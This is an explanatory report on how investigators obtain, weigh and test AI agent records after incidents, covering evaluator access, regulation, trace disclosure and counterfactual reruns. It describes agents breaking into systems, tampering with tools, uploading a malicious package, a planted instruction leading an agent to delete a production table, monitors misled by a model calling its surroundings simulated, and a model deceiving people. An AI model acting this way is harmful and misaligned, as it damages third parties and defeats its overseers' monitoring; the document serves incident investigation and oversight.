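OpenAI imposed stricter terms for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June. OpenAI supplied the raw trace through an API, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and METR (2026) states that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR had published the Frontier Risk Report a month earlier without needing OpenAI's approval.

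In both projects, the companies gave METR access to models that it could run on its own tests. An incident investigator needs stored traces of past runs, and usually has to rely on the provider to find them. Anthropic's September 2026 agreement with METR on the Claude break-ins covers such records. Anthropic promised to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let its own employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

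These terms are generous compared with the six days that Wijk and colleagues spent at OpenAI. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was a separate project, about the pace of Anthropic's research.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. An evaluator with such access could look for traces from an incident without waiting for the company to select them.

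On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving METR this kind of access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, among others. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. SecureBio has the lowest, at which evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR has the highest level, which gives it similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee.

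OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms differ considerably.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Company hardware, offices and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
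| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, relevant training data, test results, and behaviour that monitors have flagged | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model, transcripts from its training and tests, and monitoring records | One training run, though it is OpenAI's largest of its kind so far |
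| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

The fourth OpenAI assessor, Goodfire, studies how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He considers all four organisations good choices but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

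Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She adds that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

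Internal staff messages can matter as much as traces after an incident. Investigators cannot learn from the agents' reasoning why OpenAI staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert in June, but they might learn it from the staff's messages to each other.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but the admission comes from OpenAI's own announcement. OpenAI's programme is useful but falls well short of employee-like access.

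METR's access at Anthropic comes much closer, but it would not help the web shop, because the trace of the deleted table is customer data, which that access excludes. For METR to read it, the shop would probably have to consent and Anthropic would have to make an exception. The restriction keeps strangers from reading customers' files. It matters less for the Claude break-ins and the Hugging Face attack, which happened during the companies' own tests.

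Excluding legally privileged material could also keep traces from investigators. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often direct the internal inquiry, and the company may claim that its analysis is confidential legal advice. The raw trace should be harder to withhold on that ground because it existed before the lawyers became involved. The parties could avoid this dispute by agreeing explicitly that original records are never privileged.

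Embedded evaluators could still improve later investigations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A team already on site would also know which records exist. Wijk and colleagues had to work that out over several visits.

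### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but cannot ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

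Under an unusual rule, Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A raw trace could provide the independent evidence, so evaluators have a reason to insist on original records as well as interviews.

METR's November report shows that redactions can weaken even a well-informed account. Using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended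 them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster.

His argument is reasonable for a description of training methods but much weaker for a passage in which an agent decides to use a stolen password, since few such passages would help a competitor build a better model.

### Regulators

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the United States had no federal rule requiring companies to report AI incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better requirements on sharing information. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face's CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*, Congressman Nathaniel Moran had proposed a bill in June that would give companies seven days to report breaches to the Commerce Department. A week is enough time to warn victims, but far too little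 to work out from thousands of transcripts why the agents acted as they did.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, can apply to unreleased models, because a developer reporting an incident must state whether it involved internal use. Otherwise, the developer must give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened. Most incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The clause that best fits the Hugging Face attack covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

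The European Union has broader powers. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Article 91 allows the European Commission to request any further information it needs to check whether a provider is complying, and Article 92 allows it to request access to the model. Neither article mentions reasoning traces, but Article 91 is broad enough to cover them if the Commission can explain why it needs them. The Next Web notes that the EU's enforcement powers took effect only recently and that the responsible unit is small.

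Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice. Under the code's third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, companies would report the chain of events behind a serious incident, as far as they can reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis. A provider could hardly do this for the web shop's deletion without reading the trace, but the regulator would receive the provider's conclusions. Ezell and colleagues also pointed out that the EU had not yet described what information such an analysis should use.

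The AI Act may not cover every unreleased model. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption applies. The Commission could answer that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, or that the test had extended into the real world, but it is unclear who would win.

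### Courts

A lawsuit may be the strongest way to get a trace from an unwilling provider. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can order a party to produce them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Raw traces would be obvious evidence in such a case, and OpenAI would probably ask the court to restrict who may read them.

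In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the copyright suit brought by The New York Times and other publishers. These were visible conversations, so the order does not settle whether hidden reasoning deserves more protection as a trade secret. But it shows that a court can order disclosure despite the number of records and the privacy of the people in them.

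A court cannot order a company to produce text that no longer exists. Companies that expect a lawsuit generally have to stop deleting relevant records, so an early letter from a victim's lawyer can help preserve them even if the victim never sues. Litigation can take years, so if the web shop needs to decide this week whether to give its agent access to the invoices, it would do better to negotiate.

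### Proposals for disclosure

Ezell and colleagues say a company's incident report should include redacted logs, the exact model version, and details of the tools the agent used. It should also include harmless settings that help someone rerun the incident, such as the random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. The company should keep the complete logs, including reasoning traces, and documents on how it trained and changed the system, which investigators could then request.

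For severe incidents, they also want secure access to the same version of the model, which would let an investigator rerun the web shop's agent without the planted line.

Delangue wants a law requiring companies to disclose attacks by their agents, along with what he calls "agent traces". He compares an agent attack to a leak of personal data, which companies in many places already have to report. He told CBS, as quoted by The Next Web, that traces are "what the engineers asked the agents" and the steps the agents then took. He hopes investigators could use them to tell human error from a fault in the system or the model.

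A company could meet that description by releasing the instructions and the action log, without any hidden reasoning. Those records would still be valuable, especially to other companies that want to protect themselves against the same attack. In the web shop case, though, the same records left three explanations open. A law based on Delangue's proposal would have to name the raw trace if legislators wanted to include it.

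### Publication, on-site reading, searches and deposits

A provider can make the evidence in its traces available in four main ways.

| Method | What outsiders gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the traces | Anyone can check the wording and look for things the company missed | Passwords, victims' data and attack methods may become public too |
| Let investigators read them on site | A few outsiders can read the originals and ask for more | The provider decides whom to invite and may limit time, records and quotations |
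| Search them for the investigators | An answer that covers far more transcripts than people could read | Outsiders can't tell what the search missed |
| Deposit a copy with a third party | The provider can no longer lose or change the only copy | Thieves have another target |

Anthropic has tried publication on a small scale, releasing the transcript of the most serious Claude break-in so that others could build on its analysis. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

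The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack would be much harder to publish because they are very long and come from hundreds of agents. Someone would have to find every password and private file in them, including Hugging Face's own. A sensible compromise is to publish the passages that support the main findings, with enough surrounding text to judge them, and let independent readers check the rest in private.

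Searches by the provider can cover far more text. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cyber test, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting files for METR, it noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

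Anthropic found the missed incident only because it had to prepare records for someone else, which is a good argument for outside access. The miss also means an investigator should ask a provider which transcripts it searched, and test the search on known incidents.

The reasoning an AI reviewer reads can also mislead it. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which examine a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was happening.

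Anthropic at first drew a similar conclusion, reporting in July that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude wrote. Readers of a published trace could not have run this experiment without access to the model, so a provider that releases a trace should also let someone test the model.

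### The cost of holding a copy

A third party that holds raw traces has to guard them about as well as the provider does. The experience METR (2026) described in August shows how difficult this is for a small organisation. METR sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity and puts hidden reasoning in the second-highest, along with outputs from unreleased models. Only secrets such as model designs, release dates and internal incidents rank higher.

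In March 2026 an attacker got into a researcher's web application that had accidentally been left open to the internet, and prompted an agent there to reveal a key for using public AI models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests also use very large amounts of text. The researcher had no access to hidden reasoning, so the separation between access levels kept it from the attacker.

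In May, METR was the target of a sustained campaign by attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished test data accessible. The viewer's database should have held only data from public models, but someone had accidentally included some more sensitive material. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. METR believes that the attackers, who had briefly probed the same part of the site, did not find the bug or get any private data.

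METR responded by shutting down nearly all its public services, and its staff temporarily lost access to sensitive data. It has since hired a head of security, increased its use of an outside security firm and moved its public applications to a separate system. It also plans to hire a full-time security engineer. METR doesn't give a total cost, but a victim's law firm or a small regulator would struggle to match these precautions for a single case.

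A depository could reduce the risk from a break-in by storing only encrypted copies of the traces and leaving the key with the provider or a court. Thieves would get unreadable text, and the provider could not destroy the evidence by deleting its own copy. A provider that held the key could still destroy the key, so a court or another independent body would be a better holder.

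## How much weight should each kind of record carry?

The web shop should consult the records in order of reliability, starting with system records that the agent could not have changed, then the action log, the raw trace, the summary and finally the closing report. It should use each record only for what the more reliable ones leave open. If two records disagree about a fact, the shop should believe the more reliable one. But the system records and action log show very little about why the agent acted, so the shop may still have to rely on the trace for that.

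The database server keeps its own log, which might show that the "orders" table was deleted at 14:02:11 by a command from the agent's account. The version history of the project folder might show who added the planted line to the notes file, and when. These records could establish that there was an attacker, but not that the agent obeyed the planted line.

| Record | What the shop can take from it | Trust it more if | Trust it less if |
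|---|---|---|---|
| System records | What changed, when, and from which account | The agent had no write access to them | The agent had administrator rights |
| Action log | What the agent read and did, in order | Its entries match the system records | The agent could tamper with its tools, as some did in the Hugging Face attack |
| Raw trace | What the model wrote about the rule, the database and the planted line | The task was hard enough to need written reasoning | The trace is very short, or training penalised suspicious remarks |
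| Summary | Remarks that survived the summariser | The provider can confirm them against the trace | It is empty, or mentions a check that the log does not contain |
| Closing report | What the agent told the developer | The shop can check its claims | The agent wrote it in reply to an accusation |

Training could make an agent's own report more useful. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) taught agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, this cut the share of attacks that succeeded undetected from 56% to 6%. If the web shop's agent had been trained this way, the lack of a report would be some evidence against a deliberate violation. It would not rule out a mistake, because an agent that confuses two databases has no misbehaviour to report.

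The shop should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the trace contains "this must be the test database" and the summary repeats it, the shop has one piece of evidence. A server log that confirms an entry in the action log counts as separate evidence, because different software wrote it.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the shop has studied the system records and the action log, and puts the chance that the agent knew the rule about production at 30%. Here "knew" means that the model took the rule into account before it deleted the table, whether or not it wrote this down. Suppose also that the rule appears in the raw trace in 80% of cases where the model knew it and 2% of cases where it didn't. The 2% could include cases where the model copied out all its instructions at the start and then ignored them.

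In 1,000 accidents of this kind, the agent would know the rule in 300 and not in 700. The rule would appear in the trace in 240 of the 300 cases where the agent knew it (80%) and in 14 of the 700 where it didn't (2%). If the shop finds the rule in the trace, the chance that the agent knew it is 240 out of 254, or about 94%. If the shop doesn't find it, the chance is 60 out of 746, or about 8%.

Now suppose the shop has only a summary, and that the summariser keeps half of all mentions at random and never invents one.

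| What the shop finds | Agent knew | Agent did not know | Chance that it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the rule | 240 | 14 | 94% |
| Trace does not mention it | 60 | 686 | 8% |
| Summary mentions the rule | 120 | 7 | 94% |
| Summary does not mention it | 180 | 693 | 21% |

A mention of the rule carries as much weight in the summary as in the trace, because the summariser halved both the 240 and the 14, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The lack of a mention carries much less weight in the summary than in the trace, because in 120 of the 180 knowing cases where the summary doesn't mention the rule, the trace did and the summariser cut it.

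A summary becomes even less informative if the summariser drops incriminating remarks more often than harmless ones. Suppose it keeps half of the harmless mentions but only a tenth of those from knowing cases. Mentions then survive in the summaries of 24 knowing cases and 7 others. Because a larger share of the surviving mentions are harmless, the chance that a case with a mention is a knowing one falls to 77%. If the summary has no mention, the chance is 28%, close to the shop's starting estimate.

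A mention is also weaker evidence if the summariser sometimes invents remarks. If it again cuts at random, but adds the rule to 1% of the summaries that would otherwise omit it, the probability given a mention is about 90% instead of 94%.

The results also depend on the model and on the starting estimate. If the model writes very little and mentions the rule in only 30% of knowing cases, a raw trace that doesn't mention the rule leaves the chance at 23%, which is no better than the table's result for a summary that doesn't mention it. A shop that started at 5% instead of 30% would reach only 68% after finding a mention in the trace. An investigator who publishes a percentage should also publish the assumptions behind it. The provider could help by testing how often its model mentions a rule known to have influenced it.

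### Rerunning the agent

Even a clear mention of the rule or the planted line does not prove that either one caused anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this is true of everything an agent has seen during a run. A reader of the finished transcript can't tell what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it.

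The remedy is to run the agent again with the suspected cause removed:

1. Restore copies of the databases, the project files and the conversation as they were before the action.
2. Let the agent continue many times with nothing changed, and count how often it deletes the table.
3. Restore everything again, remove one suspected cause, such as the planted line, and let the agent continue as many times as before.
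4. Compare the two rates.

Step 2 needs the unchanged runs because an agent may behave differently on a second attempt by chance. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, reran agents that had made mistakes in the simulated back office of an online shop. They replaced one action, let the agent continue five times, and subtracted the success rate of five runs with the original action from the success rate of the changed runs. Only 62 of the 124 clear failures they collected recurred reliably enough for this test.

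Restarting just before the deletion may be too late. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer service agent that reads a planted instruction to issue a refund, decides to pay, and then calls the refund tool. The call only carries out a decision made in the previous step, so changing it would not reveal where the decision came from. Shah's method has the agent redo each step in turn to find the last one where a fresh attempt still changes the outcome. Canale and Soulis got a compatible result when they asked AI models to repair failed runs. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step, instead of letting it choose the step, lowered its score by 17 points.

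The web shop should restart its runs from a point before the agent opened the notes file. The model may have adopted the planted line in its reasoning as soon as it read the file, and deleting the line afterwards would leave that reasoning in place. Editing the conversation can also make the provider's API drop the reasoning that followed. The edited runs would then lack both the planted line and the old reasoning, so the shop could not tell which omission changed the result. If the runs with and without the line both start before the agent opened the file, the agent writes new reasoning in both.

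### Two causes at once

Suppose the shop runs the agent 100 times in each of four versions of the accident. The results below are invented.

| | Addresses unlabelled, as in the accident | Second address labelled "production" |
|---|---|---|
| Planted line present | 60 deletions | 6 deletions |
| Planted line removed | 8 deletions | 2 deletions |

Removing the line prevents most deletions, and so does labelling the address, so the attack and the mistake were both part of the cause. The agent apparently followed the planted instruction, but mostly when it could not tell that the database was real. If the number in the top right had been 55 instead of 6, the agent would have been going ahead even with a clear label, which would point to a knowing violation. Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 after one of its break-ins were a test of this kind.

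These rates describe what the agent tends to do, so they can't show what happened in one run. Since the agent also deleted the table 8 times without the line, roughly 8 of every 60 such accidents would probably have happened anyway.

When two causes work together to produce a harm, testing them one at a time can make each seem fully responsible, because removing either prevents the harm. Shah handles this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each step contributes over different combinations of the others. In an artificial case where the harm needed two bad steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility and a third, irrelevant step almost none. The web shop doesn't need the formula, but it should include runs that change two things at once.

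Experiments on agents also show that several causes can combine to produce a behavior. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The model could read a file revealing that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. The rate fell to 35% when Aditya and Gerson removed the ethically troubling content, and to about 3% only when they removed several possible motives together. Ethical content had the largest effect of any single factor, but it was not the reason the model gave most often.

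The number of runs also matters. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses for each version of a prompt, which is enough to detect large effects. With 30 runs on each side, the gap between 60% and 8% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for 100 runs. Measuring an accident that the agent repeats once in 500 attempts would take thousands of runs.

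### Restoring the right state

A restored copy can differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls sometimes failed at random, then restored each one several times. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored copies always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

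The saved files left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every difference disappeared. An investigator should therefore compare a restored copy with the original run, since two copies can agree and both be wrong. The final result of the task was the same every time, so an error like this may not matter much to the web shop, but nobody measured its effect on a model's choices.

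The date is a more obvious problem for the shop. The rows in the "orders" table were from the day of the accident, so they would look old in a rerun two weeks later unless the shop set back the test machine's clock. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies record details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, which would make such differences between the original run and the rerun easier to avoid.

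The shop must also cut the copy off from real customers, payments and email, or the reruns could cause new harm. An agent might recognise such an isolated copy as a test and behave better. Aditya and Gerson checked for this with Kimi K2.5 and found that it behaved nearly the same whether or not it remarked that it might be in a test. That is reassuring, but it covers only one model in one scenario.

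### Testing a sentence in the trace

Investigators with the raw trace can also test the reasons written in it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how much a single sentence matters. They cut the trace off just before the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and selected the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. They then compared the final answers from these with the answers from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence.

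Suppose the web shop's provider did this for the sentence "The second address must be the test database." If the agent deleted the table just as often without that sentence, the mistake probably didn't cause the deletion. The provider would also have to check that the model didn't restate the idea a few lines down, a problem Macar and colleagues dealt with in their later blackmail experiments.

*Thought Anchors* found that sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation. The results come from one small model working on ten hard mathematics problems, so they may not apply to agents. But they agree with Mouseli and Moayedi's log file experiments, in which the agent followed the plan at the end of its reasoning rather than the stated fact. An investigator short of time could test the planning sentences first.

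Time and money limit this kind of testing. The traces in the study averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence 100 times means generating more than 14,000 continuations for a single trace. A provider could do that after a serious accident, but hardly for every complaint.

This test requires the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it. A customer of a hosted model has neither, so only the provider, or an investigator with the provider's help, can run the test. An organization that runs an open-weight model could do it alone.

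### What the deployer can test alone

The shop can do all the other reruns without the raw trace. It needs its saved requests, copies of its own systems and ordinary access to the model. It can remove the planted line, label the address, reword the rule or take away the agent's access to the notes file, and count deletions each time.

Access to the model's internals might not give investigators better answers. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity while it works. AI agents had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, and agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Most of the behaviours in the study were simple, such as coding errors, so the tools may be more useful for something like deception. Investigators should still ask for a rerun when a provider claims to have found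 the cause of an accident by looking inside the model.

Without the trace, the shop lacks ideas about what to remove. Aditya and Gerson start their investigations by reading the reasoning because it suggests hypotheses to test. In one case, DeepSeek R1 deceived people, apparently to stay consistent with its supposed earlier behaviour, which the researchers had made up for the experiment. Someone with only an action log might never have thought to test that. The web shop would test for a mistaken system, a broken rule and a planted instruction, but could miss a fourth cause.

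### When the model has changed or gone

A rerun tests the provider's current model, which may have replaced the one involved in the accident. Suppose the new version deletes the table in 2 of 100 unchanged runs. The shop can't tell whether the old version would have done so in 60 or only rarely. It should therefore do the unchanged runs within days of the accident, even if it has no theory yet about the cause.

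A similar model is a poor substitute for the original. In Aditya and Gerson's email scenario, Kimi K2.5 often blew the whistle, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. A substitute may also be unable to use the original model's encrypted reasoning blocks.

Even an unchanged hosted model won't repeat a run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests, with the same random seed, to a model run by another company, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to compare rates over many runs rather than expect a rerun to reproduce the accident.

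If the provider has withdrawn the model completely, nobody outside the company can rerun it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were in this position. A provider that retires a model involved in an accident should keep a working copy for investigators, along with the settings and software it used.
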